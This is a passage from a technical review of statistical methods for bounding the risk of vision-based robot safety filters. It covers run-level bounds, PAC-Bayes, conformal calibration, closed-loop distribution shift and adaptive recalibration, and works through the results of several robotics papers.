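Engineers who can't assume independence can use the union bound, which adds the probabilities of the individual misses. Here it gives 100 × 1% = 100%, which is uninformative. The one-step theorem from Mootz and colleagues has the same problem, because at their 2% level the sum reaches 100% after 50 steps.

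A miss rate of 0.01% would reduce the sum for 100 hazards to 1%, but showing a rate that low with 99% confidence requires about 46,000 test hazards without a miss.

As in the earlier example with 30 hazards, the real chance of at least one miss depends on how the misses are correlated. Luo and colleagues argue that correlation matters little to an individual driver, who rarely faces more than one dangerous situation, but may matter to a company with a large fleet. On two real driving datasets, they found that missed warnings were not highly correlated. Lower correlation makes it less likely that a company will face many failures at once, but it raises the risk per run because the same number of misses is spread over more runs.

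### One example per run

Engineers can solve this problem by counting runs instead of decisions. Successive images from one run are closely related, but runs are independent of each other if engineers draw their starting conditions independently. For this reason, *Gaussian Mixture-Based Inverse Perception Contract for Uncertainty-Aware Robot Navigation* (2026) states its bound on perception errors over whole trials.

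Park and colleagues use this idea to bound the share of unsafe runs. In their setup, the robot never returns to the nominal policy once the backup has taken over. It stops, perhaps to ask a person for help, and the run ends, so only the first hazard in a run matters. If the classifier catches that hazard, the robot brakes safely and meets no others; otherwise, the run counts as unsafe whatever happens next.

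Let p be the share of runs in which the nominal policy, driving without a filter, reaches a hazard. Let m be the share of those runs in which the classifier would accept the first hazard. The theorem is

share of filtered runs that are unsafe ≤ p × m.

To see why, compare the filtered robot with an unfiltered one that starts from the same place:

1. Suppose the filtered run is unsafe. By the earlier induction argument, the classifier must have accepted a hazard. Take the first hazard in the run.
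2. The classifier rejected nothing before that point, since a rejection would have ended the run. So the filtered robot has taken only nominal actions.
3. The unfiltered robot has therefore taken the same actions, seen the same images and reached the same hazard, which is its first one too.
4. So every unsafe filtered run matches an unfiltered run whose first hazard the classifier accepts. The share of such runs is p × m.

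Because of the third step, engineers can estimate both p and m from recordings of the unfiltered policy, before they switch the filter on. They also don't need the union bound, because a run has only one first hazard.

The published proof differs slightly in the third step, which uses the claim that images of the first hazard have the same distribution with and without the filter. This is not quite true if the classifier also rejects safe actions, because those refusals end some runs early. If they end every run heading for an easily detected hazard, the filtered robot will meet only hazards that are hard to detect, and the classifier's miss rate will be higher. The theorem still holds, because unnecessary refusals cannot increase the number of unsafe runs.

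### From the theorem to a threshold

Park and colleagues estimate p and m from calibration runs and use a Clopper-Pearson upper limit for each. To get 99% confidence overall, they require 99.5% for each limit. They then search for the highest threshold at which the product of the two limits stays within the target.

By default, their experiment used 20,000 calibration runs, a target of at most 10% unsafe runs and 99% confidence. The nominal policy was unsafe in about 70% of runs, which would give about 14,000 unsafe runs to calibrate on. The upper limit on p is then 70.9%, so the upper limit on m can be as high as

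10% / 70.9% ≈ 14.1%.

The classifier can miss about 1,860 of the 14,000 first hazards, or 13.3%, before the upper limit on m exceeds this figure. A classifier with this miss rate is good enough for the claim, but the claim is weak because it allows one run in ten to be unsafe.

A better nominal policy reaches fewer hazards, so the classifier has fewer to catch, but engineers also have fewer to test it on. Suppose the delivery robot reaches a hazard in 2% of its runs and the target is 0.1%. In 20,000 runs, there would be about 400 first hazards, and the classifier could miss no more than six of them, or 1.5%, to meet the target with 99% confidence. This limit is stricter than the 5% found by dividing 0.1% by 2%, because it allows for the uncertainty of testing on only 400 hazards.

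The result also applies only to runs of the length the engineers recorded. A robot that drives for twice as long has more time to reach a hazard, so p is higher. The hazards it meets later may also be harder to recognise.

### The test in AI Habitat

Park and colleagues tested the method in AI Habitat, a simulator of indoor spaces. The robot used colour images and a learned navigation policy that came with the simulator, and had to avoid hitting furniture and other obstacles. They trained the classifier on 500 runs of up to 100 steps each, then calibrated it on the separate set of 20,000.

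The method met the target at every level tested, unlike the two thresholds described earlier, which treat the score as an accurate probability. A version that used plain estimates in place of the confidence limits performed about as well, but it has no guarantee. The similar performance is expected with so much data, because both upper limits are within one percentage point of the estimates. With a few hundred runs, the limits would be much further from the estimates.

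The filter reduced how often the robot reached its goal, and in this setup no filter could have increased it. A filtered run that reaches the goal contains only nominal actions, so the unfiltered robot would have reached it the same way. Since the nominal policy was safe in only about 30% of runs, no more than about 30% of filtered runs can be both safe and successful. To meet the 10% target, the robot must therefore end at least 60% of its runs safely but short of the goal, which would satisfy the theorem but make the robot of little use in a real building.

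### A calibration image taken too late

The m in the theorem is the miss rate at the first hazard, which is the last moment when braking can still prevent a collision. According to the paper, however, the calibration images come from the first *unsafe* state in each run. If "unsafe" means that the robot has hit something, these images were taken too late to be useful.

In the earlier braking example, the first hazard occurs when the chair is 42 centimetres away. The first image taken in contact with the chair comes five frames later, when the chair may fill most of the image and be very easy to recognise. Suppose that at a given threshold the classifier catches 99% of obstacles on contact but only 40% at the last moment for braking. With p at 70%, the bound on unsafe runs would be 0.7% if calculated from the contact images and 42% if calculated from images of the first hazard.

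Counting only collisions can also make p too low. An unfiltered robot might swerve around the chair at a distance where it could no longer have stopped. It has passed through a hazard, but the run would count as safe because the robot hit nothing. Adding a filter could make this run worse. If the classifier misses the first hazard but rejects the next action, the robot will brake mid-swerve and may hit the chair. For the theorem to hold, p has to include every run that reaches a hazard, even if the robot hits nothing.

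The two versions are the same if engineers label a state unsafe whenever the robot could not take the next nominal action and then stop safely. Park and colleagues use this meaning when they introduce the classifier, but they describe the constraint in the AI Habitat experiment as avoiding collisions, so it is unclear which kind of image they calibrated on. If the robot comes to rest after every action, the difference is only one frame, because the only hazard is the action that causes the collision. Even then, the image should come from just before that action.

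In a simulator, engineers can find the right frame by saving the state at each step and trying the nominal action followed by braking, until they reach the first step where this leads to a collision. A 100-step run requires up to 100 braking tests.

Going back a fixed number of frames from each collision takes less work. Feldman and colleagues similarly suggest marking the state recorded several steps before a failure as unsafe. The number of frames must cover the longest time the robot needs to stop. Five frames are enough for the delivery robot at 1 metre per second, but at 2 metres per second its first hazard comes seven or eight frames before contact. Going back too far mostly causes extra refusals, so it is better to go back too far than not far enough. This shortcut still leaves out the runs in which the robot swerves and hits nothing.

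### What else the theorem assumes

Like the earlier induction argument, the theorem assumes that an action in a given state always has the same result. If the floor is sometimes slippery, there is no sharp line between hazards and safe actions, so the engineers would have to define a hazard by its probability of failure.

For most robots, a more restrictive assumption is that the run ends when the backup takes over. A delivery robot that brakes for a passer-by has to set off again, and each restart is effectively a new run with its own first hazard. Five restarts divide a delivery into six legs, and if each leg has a 10% bound, the union bound for the delivery is 60%. Even this figure requires every leg to begin in the same kinds of situations as the calibration runs, which is unlikely when the robot has just stopped in front of somebody.

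Finally, Park and colleagues guarantee safety only in their model of the environment, and say they don't address the difference between simulation and reality. To make a claim about a physical robot, engineers would need either many physical runs, including many that end in a hazard, or a separate argument that the simulator is realistic enough.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

Farid and colleagues also treat each run as one example, but use a different kind of statistics. They train a network to predict from camera images whether a fixed control policy will fail. Each run takes place in a new environment, such as a new arrangement of obstacles. The network's errors include missed failures and false alarms.

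Their work builds on earlier bounds for the policy itself. In *Probably Approximately Correct Vision-Based Planning using Motion Primitives*, Veer and Majumdar (2020) trained planners for a simulated drone and a simulated four-legged robot, and guaranteed that they would succeed in 75–80% of new environments on average. The two kinds of bound can be multiplied. If a policy fails in at most 25% of runs and a predictor misses at most 10% of those failures, then at most 2.5% of runs fail without an alarm.

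Both papers use PAC-Bayes bounds, in which engineers work with a probability distribution over networks instead of a single network. They choose one distribution, the prior, without using the data from which they will compute the bound. Training on that data then produces a second distribution, the posterior, and the robot draws its network at random from the posterior. For N environments, with probability at least 1 − δ,

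average error in new environments ≤ training error + √[(KL + ln(2√N / δ)) / 2N].

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far training has moved the posterior from the prior. Networks that memorise their training environments tend to have a large KL, which the bound adds as a penalty to their low training error. The bound holds for every possible posterior at once, so engineers can use the same environments to train the network and to compute the bound. They can also train the network to minimise the bound. *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (2026), a review, notes that roboticists use PAC-Bayes bounds both to certify policies and to train them.

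This saves less data than it seems to, because a good bound requires a good prior, and training one also takes data. For their drone, Farid and colleagues trained the prior on 10,000 simulated environments and used another 10,000 to train the posterior and compute the bound.

The penalty is also large. With 10,000 environments and 99% confidence, it is 2.2 percentage points even if the posterior equals the prior. Reducing it to one point would take about 54,000 environments. By comparison, 459 fresh runs without an error are enough to show that a finished network's error rate is below 1%. PAC-Bayes is therefore most useful where simulated runs take little compute and engineers want to train on nearly all of them.

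Farid and colleagues prefer this approach to conformal prediction, whose guarantee holds on average over calibration sets. They say a conformal guarantee that holds with high confidence for a single set is impractical except in very simple settings. But if the network is already trained, engineers can get that confidence just by choosing a stricter rank for the threshold.

### Why total error can hide missed failures

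Bounding a predictor's total error helps little when failures are rare. Farid and colleagues show this with a small example. A robot observes a number between −1 and 1, and the environment adds a hidden number from the same range. Both are drawn uniformly at random, and the robot fails if their sum is at least 1, which happens 12.5% of the time.

Even when the robot observes 0.9, it has only a 45% chance of failing, because it fails only if the hidden number is at least 0.1. Success is always more likely than failure, so the predictor with the lowest total error never raises an alarm. It is right 87.5% of the time but misses every failure. More data would not change this, because the predictor already has the lowest possible total error, which is the measure the engineers chose.

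The same weakness affects their bounds on total error. One of the robot-arm policies they tested failed in 12.4% of simulated runs, and the bound on the predictor's error for that policy was 8.7%. This bound alone does not rule out the predictor missing 70% of all failures.

They therefore also derive a class-conditional bound, which applies to

(1 − λ) × share of failures missed + λ × share of successes stopped,

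where λ is a weight between 0 and 1. Setting λ to 0 gives a bound on the missed failures alone, and setting it to 1 gives a bound on the false alarms. In simulation, the actual error rates stayed below these bounds and followed them closely as the researchers varied the importance of missed failures in training.

This bound needs a reasonable number of failures. With λ at 0, it divides the earlier penalty by a lower limit on the share of runs that fail, then adds a term for the uncertainty in that share. If 1% of 10,000 runs fail, the penalty of 2.2 percentage points becomes at least 220 points, so the bound is useless. Those runs would still contain about 100 failures, and if a finished predictor caught all of 100 fresh failures, its miss rate would be below 4.5% with 99% confidence. Farid and colleagues acknowledge that their approach, like other statistical ones, struggles with policies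 that succeed 99.9% of the time, which are the ones people might want to deploy.

### Tests on a drone and a robot arm

They tested their predictors on two physical robots, a drone and an arm. The drone had to fly past obstacles, and it stopped and landed if the predictor raised an alarm. In one setting the obstacles stood in random places, and in the other the researchers hid some behind others to make the policy fail more often. The arm had to pick up a mug, using three policies of different quality. The table shows each predictor's total error, which counts both missed failures and false alarms.

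| Task | Runs in which the policy fails (simulation) | Bound on predictor's error | Error in simulation | Error on the physical robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, random obstacles | 25.3% | 12.8% | 10.1% | 6.7% of 15 runs |
| Drone, hidden obstacles | 51.4% | 15.4% | 12.5% | 13.3% of 15 runs |
| Arm, best policy | 12.4% | 8.7% | 5.8% | 6.7% of 30 runs |
| Arm, middle policy | 22.3% | 13.0% | 10.1% | 13.3% of 30 runs |
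| Arm, worst policy | 48.5% | 14.2% | 11.8% | 13.3% of 30 runs |

The bounds are fairly tight, no more than about three percentage points above the error in simulation. One result on the physical arm is slightly above its bound, but with 30 runs this could easily be chance.

Whenever the predictor stopped the physical drone, the researchers repeated the flight without it to see whether the drone would have crashed. Across the 30 flights there were 11 real failures, and the predictor caught all of them. It also stopped three flights that would have succeeded. This is an encouraging result, but 11 failures are very few. The 95% upper limit on the miss rate is

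1 − 0.05^(1/11) ≈ 24%.

Even this figure combines two predictors in two different settings. For the nine hidden-obstacle failures alone, the upper limit on the miss rate is 28%. On the physical arm, the predictors missed 2 of 23 failures across the three policies, which gives an upper limit of about 25%.

The drone also used simulated depth images for these flights instead of a real camera. A computer generated the images from the positions of the drone and the obstacles, which a motion capture system measured. The tests therefore included the drone's real motion but not the glare, blur and missing readings of a real sensor. For the arm, which did use a camera, "failure" included not lifting the mug as well as pressing on it with more than 20 newtons of force. Many of the arm's failures would therefore not have been dangerous.

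Their bounds also have a timing problem, like the one in Park and colleagues' data. The drone needs about half a second to stop, and the predictor receives ten images in that time. The researchers trained the predictor to raise the alarm early enough for the drone to stop, but the bound counts any alarm before the crash as a success, even one that comes only one image before it. Engineers could correct this by counting an alarm as a miss if it comes fewer than ten images before the crash. The theorem would still apply, since it holds for any error measure between 0 and 1, but the bound would probably be higher.

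### What later work changed

These two papers established the main ways of bounding a vision-based filter's risk over a whole run. Since then, researchers have reduced the number of failures needed for calibration, and many have stopped trying to bound missed failures.

Feldman and colleagues showed that conformal prediction can give a bound for whole runs from very few failures. Their warning system, described earlier, raises an alarm near the stored final states of unsafe runs. If a new run becomes unsafe, its final state comes from the same distribution as the stored ones, so the system fails to recognise it with probability at most ε. A run with no alarm has none at its final state, so the probability that an unsafe run raises no alarm is also at most ε. If the policy is unsafe in a share β of its runs, then at most a share εβ of all runs become unsafe without a warning. Park and colleagues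 use the same product.

This theorem allows random motion because it covers only the warning, not what happens afterwards. It also needs very little data. If a policy is unsafe in 70% of runs and the target is 10%, ε has to be one in seven, and six recorded failures are enough to calibrate the system. The guarantee then holds on average over calibration sets, and a system calibrated on six failures would probably raise many false alarms. The main problem is that the first alarm may come only in the final state. An alarm that late helps only if the people labelling the runs stop them while the robot can still avoid the danger.

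In the test with camera images, a simulated drone had to fly through a gate. One of the researchers watched 200 flights and stopped 45 as unsafe. The team calibrated the system on 30 unsafe and 100 safe flights, tested it on the rest, and repeated this with 20 random splits. The average miss rate stayed below ε for all four ways of compressing the images. Simple statistical compression, fitted to the safe flights, led to fewer false alarms than CLIP, a large pretrained vision model.

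Feldman and colleagues also studied a drone that resumes its normal policy after the backup steers it back towards a previously safe route. In 50 simulated runs, collisions fell from 52% to 14%. The product εβ would be 5.2%, but they describe it as only a heuristic limit for this drone because its backup can also fail. In a larger comparison with 500 runs at each setting, the collision rate came close to this limit.

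Many other recent methods, like *SAFE*, calibrate only on successful runs. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) argue that recording examples of failure is often impossible without endangering the robot and its surroundings. Their detector, FIPER, raises an alarm only if the images look unfamiliar and the policy's proposed actions are unusually uncertain. They calibrate both signals on successful runs to limit the chance of a false alarm at any time during a run.

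Requiring two signals can only reduce the number of alarms, so the limit on false alarms still holds for the combination. But it can increase missed failures, which the calibration does not limit. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) proves a similar limit on the chance of a false alarm at any point during a successful run.

The usual procedure is to record the highest score in each successful run and base the threshold on these maxima. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) sets the threshold so that about 90% of the calibration runs would raise no alarm. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses 19 successful runs for each task and sets the threshold at the largest of the 19 maxima. By the earlier ranking argument, a new successful run then has at most a 1 in 20 chance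 of a false alarm. The surgical study counts a failure as detected if the alarm comes when the failure begins or later. Such an alarm could help a surgeon limit the damage, but it comes too late for a filter meant to prevent the failure.

Scoring a detector over whole runs can also make it look better than it is. *EgoOddball* (2026), which studies how run length affects a detector's score, cites an example from *RESCUE*. A simple counter of the boundaries between the robot's chunks of actions scored 1.000, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. A counter can score this well if failed runs continue until the time limit while successful ones end as soon as the task is complete, so a high score over whole runs is not evidence that a detector would warn anyone in time.

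Physical robots still provide very few failures to learn from or test on. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) reports at most 11 failures on a real stove task and 14 on a real two-cup task. On the cup task, the best monitor caught 8 of the 14 failures, with one false alarm. It caught all six failures on the second cup but none of the four on the first, because those four runs ended before the robot reached any state the monitor had learned to recognise.

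## Keeping the guarantee valid once the robot acts on it

The calibration methods described so far assume the robot will meet the same kinds of hazard as in the calibration set. Switching on the filter can make that assumption false, because the filter changes what the robot does and therefore what it sees next. This is an example of closed-loop shift, a change in the robot's situations caused by its own filter or planner.

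Suppose engineers record the delivery robot driving under its nominal policy, without a filter, and use the hazards in those recordings to set the threshold. In 90% of these hazards the robot is heading for furniture or a wall, and the classifier misses 0.5% of them. In the other 10% the robot is setting off from rest with a person close by. Those are harder to judge, and the classifier misses 5.5% of them. The overall miss rate is

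0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 5.5% = 1%.

With the filter on, the robot brakes more often, so it starts from rest more often, usually right next to whatever made it stop. If half of all hazards now involve a person nearby, the miss rate is 3%, even though the classifier and threshold haven't changed. Lowering the threshold might not solve this, because the robot would then stop even more often and the mix of hazards would shift again.

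People's reactions add to the shift. Someone who would have waited for a moving robot may step in front of one that has just braked. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, call this kind of change "endogenous distribution shift" because it starts with a change in the robot's own controller.

### Where the conformal proof fails

Conformal calibration assumes exchangeability, so a new hazard's score, when ranked with the n calibration scores, is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places. Closed-loop shift breaks this assumption. With 199 calibration hazards and a 5% level, a new hazard is missed if its score is among the lowest 10 of 200. If hazards tend to score lower once the filter is on, more than 5% of new hazards will be missed.

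The new hazard depends on the robot's policy, the policy depends on the threshold, and the threshold depends on the calibration scores. Swapping the new hazard with a calibration hazard would therefore change the joint distribution, even if the runs are independent. A larger calibration set doesn't help, since it only describes the old situations more precisely.

*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman et al., 2026) gives an example in which calibration turns a system that is always safe into one that always fails. A vehicle on a straight line must stay to the right of zero. The controller's model predicts that a positive command moves the vehicle right, but it actually moves the vehicle left. All the calibration runs use a small negative command, so the vehicle moves right, away from zero. Calibration then sets a limit on the error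 in the model's predicted velocity that covers 90% of the runs, about 1.34 with the paper's numbers. To allow for an error of that size, the new controller gives a large positive command near zero, and the vehicle crosses zero from every starting point.

The example shows that closed-loop shift can completely invalidate a guarantee, although few engineers would deploy a model with the wrong sign. It also shows that extra caution can cause the failure if it relies on a model that is wrong about the new actions.

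### What stopping for good avoids

Park and colleagues' bound on whole runs still holds with the filter on because their robot never returns to the nominal policy after a rejection. Until the rejection, people react to the robot as they did in the calibration runs. The run then ends, so the intervention can't lead to new hazards.

This rule doesn't prevent shift between runs. After a few weeks, staff may have learned that the robot always gives way and start walking closer to it, so later runs will differ from the calibration runs from the start. Retraining the nominal policy also changes the runs. A delivery robot that has to set off again after braking doesn't follow the rule, so its engineers need another solution.

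### Freezing the system and testing complete runs

The simplest solution is to test the filtered robot itself. Engineers fix the nominal policy, classifier, threshold and backup, then do new, complete runs and count the failures. The test data then come from the policy the robot will use.

*Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2025) uses this approach for a simulated car that has to overtake a slower vehicle without hitting an oncoming one. The filter uses a learned safety value like a latent safety filter's, but its input is ten numbers describing the three vehicles' positions and motion instead of images.

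Tabbara and colleagues first calibrate when the filter should take over. For 10,000 states, each from a different run, they compare the predicted safety value with the value that the learned safety policy actually achieves. They then subtract a margin from future predictions to allow for most of the overestimates. They acknowledge that this margin affects how soon the car switches to the safety policy, so the states it meets may no longer be exchangeable with the calibration states.

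They therefore add a second stage, in which they run the finished system N times and count the k runs that include a failure. In their theorem, the probability of a safe run follows a Beta(N − k, k + 1) distribution. Since a fixed system has a fixed probability of a safe run, the result is easier to interpret as a Clopper-Pearson lower limit, which uses the same distribution. If there are no failures, the limit at 95% confidence is

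0.05^(1/N),

so 1,000 runs without a failure support a safety rate of at least 99.7%. A single failure would lower this to 99.5%.

The paper's filters fall far below that level. A version that combines five separately trained networks failed in 2 of 50 trials, which supports a safety rate of only 88%. Without a filter, the car failed in 46% of trials.

In the trials, a larger margin did not consistently reduce failures, even though it makes the safety policy take over earlier, which should be safer. Of the five networks tested separately at the same calibration level, the one with the largest margin failed in 22% of trials and the one with the smallest in 2%. Tabbara and colleagues suggest that the large margin made the safety policy take over far from the other vehicles, in situations that were rare in its training.

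On a fixed set of hazards, a stricter threshold never adds misses, so engineers can try as many thresholds as they like. In complete runs, a stricter threshold could lead to more failures, so comparing thresholds on those runs needs the same correction as comparing different networks.

The same test would work for a camera-based filter, because it needs only the number of runs and the number of failures. The main drawback is time. Showing a 99.9% safety rate takes 2,995 five-minute deliveries without a failure, or about 250 hours. The runs have to be independent and typical of later use, which is hard to arrange if staff behave differently while engineers are watching. Any change to the threshold, the network or the brakes also means starting the count again.

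### Recalibrating in rounds

Engineers who expect to keep changing the system can instead recalibrate in rounds. They run the filtered robot, calibrate on the new data, update the filter and repeat. The new data is harder to label than the original recordings because the filter blocks every action it rejects. Engineers have to simulate those actions to find out which were hazardous.

Three recent papers develop this approach for robots that keep a calibrated distance from obstacles or other agents, or allow for a calibrated error in their own model. None uses camera images, and all their tests are in simulation, but the circular problem is the same. A larger safety distance changes the robot's route, which changes how the other agents move, which changes the distance the robot should keep.

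Binny and Dixit study simulated vehicles that cross a circular area and avoid each other. A network predicts where the other vehicles will go, and conformal prediction gives the distance by which the predictions may be wrong. In each round, they collect 250 runs with the current controller and calculate a new distance. To avoid sudden changes, they move only part of the way towards it:

next distance = (1 − γ) × current distance + γ × newly calculated distance.

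If γ is 0.8, the current distance is 1 metre and the newly calculated distance is 0.5 metres, the next distance is 0.6 metres. The updates stop when the distance barely changes between rounds.

The table compares this with calibrating once on 1,000 runs. In the last column, the prediction network is also retrained each round. "Outside the region" is the share of predictions where a vehicle was farther from its predicted position than the calibrated distance.

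| | Calibrated once | Recalibrated in rounds | Recalibrated and retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles: outside the region (target 15%) | 0.3% | 12.4% | 4.1% |
| Two vehicles: runs with a collision | 0% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Two vehicles: successful runs | 90.5% | 96.5% | 97% |
| Three vehicles: outside the region (target 10%) | 40.4% | 11% | 7.1% |
| Three vehicles: runs with a collision | 2.3% | 1% | 0% |
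| Three vehicles: successful runs | 88.5% | 87.5% | 97% |

With two vehicles, calibrating once made the controlled vehicle so cautious that it sometimes got stuck. With three vehicles, all using calibrated distances, the same procedure produced four times the target error. Closed-loop shift can therefore make a filter either too cautious or too permissive.

The guarantee applies only at a fixed point, where the distance produces behaviour that leads back to the same distance. Binny and Dixit prove that the process converges to such a point if each change in the distance causes a smaller change in the next one. This condition may not hold in practice. With three vehicles, the process met its stopping rule after four rounds, but the distances started changing again when Binny and Dixit continued without retraining the predictor. The intermediate rounds have no guarantee, which is a problem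 if they take place among real people.

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, address this by giving a guarantee for every round. They limit how much the other agents' behaviour can change when the robot's plan changes. Suppose the robot currently keeps r metres from a pedestrian's predicted path, in addition to a fixed minimum separation, and the latest data show that q metres would be enough under the current plan. Let κ be the largest change in the pedestrian's path, in metres, for each metre by which the robot changes r. The next distance r′ then has to satisfy

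r′ ≥ q + κ|r′ − r|.

The last term allows for the pedestrian's reaction to the new plan. When q is smaller than r, the smallest solution is

r′ = (q + κr) / (1 + κ).

For example, if the robot keeps 2 metres away, the data support 1 metre and κ is 0.3, the next distance is 1.23 metres. If the next round's data also support 1 metre, the robot can move to 1.05 metres. The guarantee holds at each step as the robot approaches 1 metre.

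In the experiments, the guarantee was that, with 95% confidence over the draw of calibration data, the next plan would be safe with at least 90% probability. This assumes that the first plan is already safe, the planner can find a route at the required distance, and κ is a true upper limit. The formula requires κ to be below 1, and the proof that the distances converge requires it to be below one third.

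The method was tested on a simulated car and a pedestrian who moves away from it, with 1,000 runs per round. By design, the predictor did not account for the pedestrian's reaction. With the allowance for policy changes, the distance fell and settled at about 0.78, while the pedestrian stayed within the predicted region at least as often as required. With recalibration but no allowance, the share of runs in which the pedestrian stayed within the region fell to almost zero in the early rounds, then recovered. Calibrating only once also brought that share close to zero.

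The pedestrian can leave the region without a collision. In this simulation the pedestrian moves away from the car, so some of the prediction errors may have been harmless. In a second test, with a drone flying among five others, every method avoided all collisions. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues attribute this to the other drones, which had also learned to avoid collisions.

Their 2026 paper applies the same idea to errors in a robot's model of its own motion, where the shift can occur even if nobody else is present. A simulated robot had to cross a maze of 17 round obstacles, and the target was for the error to stay within its calibrated limit in at least 90% of runs. The error stayed within the limit in 66.8% of runs when the limit was calibrated once, 87.2% with simple recalibration in each round, and 99.8% with the allowance for policy changes. The last result meets the target but suggests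 that the limit was larger than necessary. None of the three methods caused a collision.

These papers provide a stronger guarantee than Binny and Dixit's, but it depends on knowing how sensitive the system is to a change in policy. Engineers can calculate this for a simulated pedestrian, but it is harder for a real one, who might ignore the robot for several metres and then jump back. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues say their calculated limit grows exponentially with the length of the run, so it can be very cautious for long runs. They suggest estimating it from data instead, which gives up some confidence.

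For a visual classifier, the engineers would need a similar limit on changes in the danger score. There may be no useful limit, because a slightly different route can bring the glare from a window into view and change the score abruptly. The engineers would also need almost 15,000 runs per round for a 1% error level if they used the correction in both papers to get confidence for a particular calibration set. The exact binomial calculation used earlier to set the threshold would reduce this to 299.

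### Widening the bound for a changed environment

Some changes, such as a busier office or dimmer lights in winter, have nothing to do with the robot's policy. If engineers can limit how much such a change affects the scores, they can widen the bound in advance.

If the dimmer lighting lowers each hazard's danger score by at most 0.05, lowering the threshold by 0.05 is enough to keep the original bound on misses. Engineers may instead know only that the probability of any event differs by at most 0.5 percentage points between the old and new conditions. They can then calibrate for a miss rate of 0.5% to keep the true rate at or below 1%. If the difference could be a full percentage point or more, this method can't support the 1% claim unless the filter refuses everything.

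Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, try to keep the correction small by first predicting the effect of the change. They train a generative model to produce typical prediction errors for each value of something the robot can measure, such as traffic density or visibility. At run time, the robot measures the current conditions, generates synthetic errors for them, and calibrates on those errors. It then widens the result to allow for the difference between synthetic and real errors.

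The guarantee requires an upper limit on that difference, and Rahaman and colleagues say this limit can't be known without prior knowledge. They estimate it from a small amount of data from the new conditions or, if there is none, from data from similar conditions. An estimate from similar conditions is reasonable for an office that is a little busier than usual, but not for one with newly installed mirrored walls.

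They tested the method on a simulated vehicle in a two-lane corridor with two other vehicles, using ten environments that differed increasingly from the original one. The generative model was trained on data from only five of these environments. With the widened bound, the vehicle met its 90% target for prediction errors in all ten and had almost no collisions. With the original calibration, it often crashed if it planned its whole route at the start. Replanning at every step prevented many of these crashes, even where the prediction errors exceeded their bound.

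The extra safety requires more computation. Planning alone took about 42 milliseconds per step, but generating 500 to 1,000 synthetic errors increased the total to as much as half a second. That would be too slow for the delivery robot, which decides ten times a second. Rahaman and colleagues also leave closed-loop shift, the changes caused by other agents reacting to the robot, for future work.

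### Adjusting the filter while the robot drives

Instead of predicting a shift, a robot can measure its own errors and become more cautious when they grow. Adaptive conformal inference does this with a simple rule. After each prediction, it updates its working error level αₜ:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − errₜ),

where α is the target error rate, λ controls the speed of adjustment, and errₜ is 1 if the last error exceeded its limit and 0 otherwise. A lower αₜ gives a wider limit next time. With α at 0.2 and λ at 0.05, each time the limit is exceeded αₜ falls by 0.04, and each time it holds αₜ rises by 0.01. One failure therefore balances four successes, which keeps the long-run failure rate near 20%.

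This works without exchangeability, however the data change. After T steps, the share of errors above the limit differs from α by at most

(max(α, 1 − α) + λ) / (Tλ).

With the same settings, this is 17/T, which is 17 percentage points after 100 steps and about 0.6 points after the 3,000 steps in a five-minute delivery.

But the guarantee is an average over time, so it doesn't limit the risk at any particular moment. Suppose the delivery robot makes 3,000 decisions, meets 30 hazards, and errs on exactly 1% of its decisions. All 30 errors could occur at the hazards, so the robot could meet its target while missing every hazard. Adaptive methods tend to make this problem worse after a long quiet period, because each success narrows the limit a little.

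The rule also needs feedback after every step on whether the last prediction was wrong. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal use an error that the robot can observe safely, because it would often have to crash to discover a missed hazard. This error is the difference between the world model's prediction of the next latent and the latent computed from the next camera image. The adaptive rule turns recent errors into a radius around the next prediction. The filter then searches within that radius for the latent with the lowest safety value, and intervenes if this worst case is too dangerous.

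A large radius would include latents that don't correspond to any real situation, so Cao and Bansal cap it using separate calibration runs. Their theorem limits the share of steps at which the actual prediction error is larger than the radius. With the settings for their physical robot, in at least 75% of runs the error exceeds the radius in no more than 45% of steps, plus the same 17/T. This is a weak limit on prediction errors and doesn't limit failures, and they state that the method gives no formal safety guarantee. The limit also assumes that new runs are exchangeable with the calibration runs, which may not be true if the calibration runs contain no recovery manoeuvres.

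The experiments are more encouraging than the theorem. In one, a simulated car drove onto a slippery patch that made it go 50% faster than its world model predicted. The prediction error rose sharply, and the filter steered the car away from an obstacle that it hit when using the other filters.

They also made 480 runs with a physical robot arm, which had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. The arm repeated recorded motions, half of which had originally succeeded and half failed, to test whether a filter would prevent the failures without spoiling the successes. In one condition, each filter received images delayed by ten frames, or about two thirds of a second. The adaptive filter still prevented many of the failures, twice as many as the best of the other filters. It took about 40 milliseconds per decision, roughly twice as long as the others, but this was fast enough for the delivery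 robot.

The method can react only after a prediction has been wrong. On a wet floor, the delivery robot would detect a larger error only once it was already sliding, and by then it might not have room to stop.

### Recognising unfamiliar images

An out-of-distribution detector checks whether an image is unlike the network's training data. If so, the robot can brake or switch to a more cautious filter instead of relying on the danger score. Such a detector could help with smoke, a dirty lens or a type of vehicle missing from that data.

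Suppose 5% of the delivery robot's hazards appear in unfamiliar images. The classifier misses 1% of the familiar hazards and half of the unfamiliar ones, so its overall miss rate is

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 50% = 3.45%.

If the detector recognises 90% of the unfamiliar hazards and the robot then brakes in time, the robot can miss at most the remaining 10%. Its overall miss rate is at most 0.95% + 0.5%, or 1.45%. The exact figure depends on whether the detector and the classifier fail on the same images, which they may well do if they both rely on the same latent.

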